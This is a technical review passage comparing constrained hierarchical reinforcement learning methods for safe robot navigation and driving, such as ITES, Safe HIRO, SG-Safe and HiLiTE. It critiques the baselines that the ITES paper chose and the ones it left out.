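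Safe HIRO, from *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adds a safety layer to the lower level of HIRO, but its subgoals have no safety term. Training the safety layer requires a differentiable cost function, because the layer must calculate how a small change in the action would change the cost. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard provides no useful gradient for this calculation.

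Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with Safe HIRO on CarRun, a task in which a car should drive fast along a straight track without crossing the boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. They gave Safe HIRO a smooth cost that includes the distance to the walls. ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO 216. Safe HIRO had the better safety score, −480 compared with −229 (lower is safer), but that score depends on speed and distance to the walls, and ITES never entered the dangerous zone. Safe HIRO's extra caution therefore prevented no violations and probably made the car slower. The table gives no spread or number of training runs, so the reliability of the difference is hard to judge.

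The costs in ITES are also 0 or 1, but it learns a cost model whose output changes gradually. Safe HIRO's safety layer requires a smooth cost and could perhaps use a similar model, which would have allowed a comparison on the mazes.

A follow-up paper, *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023), separates planning from control and handles the constraints at the lower level. In simulation, the hierarchy maintained its performance in situations where a flat policy's performance fell as it prioritized safety.

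*Imagination-Augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lee, 2023) presents the remaining method that Gorbov and colleagues exclude, which is for city driving. Its lower-level policies imagine safe behaviours, and its upper level interprets them to decide what to do. The method had higher success rates and shorter episodes than its baselines. Gorbov and colleagues object that its options are hand-made for driving and that writing such options for their own tasks would be infeasible.

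The ITES paper doesn't discuss SPEIS, a more similar method from 2024 that trains two policies together. One proposes subgoals, and the other uses them to try to reach distant goals while staying within a limit on cumulative cost. SG-Safe, developed by Gorbov and Panov in 2026, has the same design and also works when the agent can't observe everything around it. On Safety Gym, Gorbov and Panov report an average success rate of 0.87 and a collision rate of 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.05 for the best flat baseline. In a simulator for autonomous vehicles, SG-Safe succeeded 90% of the time, while a Lyapunov-based planner with full information about the environment succeeded 34% of the time. Either SPEIS or SG-Safe would have been a natural baseline for ITES, since both learn their subgoals and keep to a cost limit.

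Another omission is a hierarchy that handled difficult Safety Gym tasks in 2023. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, let a robot learn to push a box to a goal between obstacles. The system has three layers:

1. The upper level learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a cost constraint, and outputs a position for the robot as a subgoal.
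2. A trajectory optimiser looks for a smooth series of waypoints that ends as close to the subgoal as possible and keeps a minimum distance from every obstacle. If the subgoal itself is unsafe, the path stops short of it.
3. A lower-level policy, trained in an empty environment, follows the waypoints.

In this design the upper level doesn't have to choose safe subgoals, because the optimiser handles the route. On PointPush2 and CarPush2, the harder versions of the task, the robots succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the strongest baselines with similar safety. Yang and colleagues also used the method on a real robot that pushed a box around obstacles.

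The optimiser uses multipliers to enforce its constraints. Yang and colleagues kept these fixed during training to save computation and encourage exploration, and accepted some violations. After training, they let the multipliers adjust, and violations decreased. Their method requires stationary obstacles, measurements of where those obstacles are, and knowledge of which objects are harmful to touch. ITES needs none of this information in advance. However, the optimiser checks every waypoint of the route it is about to take, while ITES checks imagined routes only during training and then relies on what the lower level has learned. Yang and colleagues aimed for zero cost, so their system cannot decide when to use part of a budget.

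The paper on ITES also omits HiLiTE, although Pankayaraj and Varakantham published it in 2023 and both of its levels learn under a single cost limit. HiLiTE is less general than ITES because its set of subgoals is fixed, but its backward values account for past cost, which ITES's critic leaves out.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gorbov and colleagues make the narrower claim that ITES is the first comprehensive method to combine a hierarchy, a learned world model and a cost limit when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and doesn't know the cost function. None of the other methods described here has that exact combination. But that is a weak reason to compare ITES with only one other constrained hierarchy, because several earlier ones could have served as baselines on at least some of the tasks.
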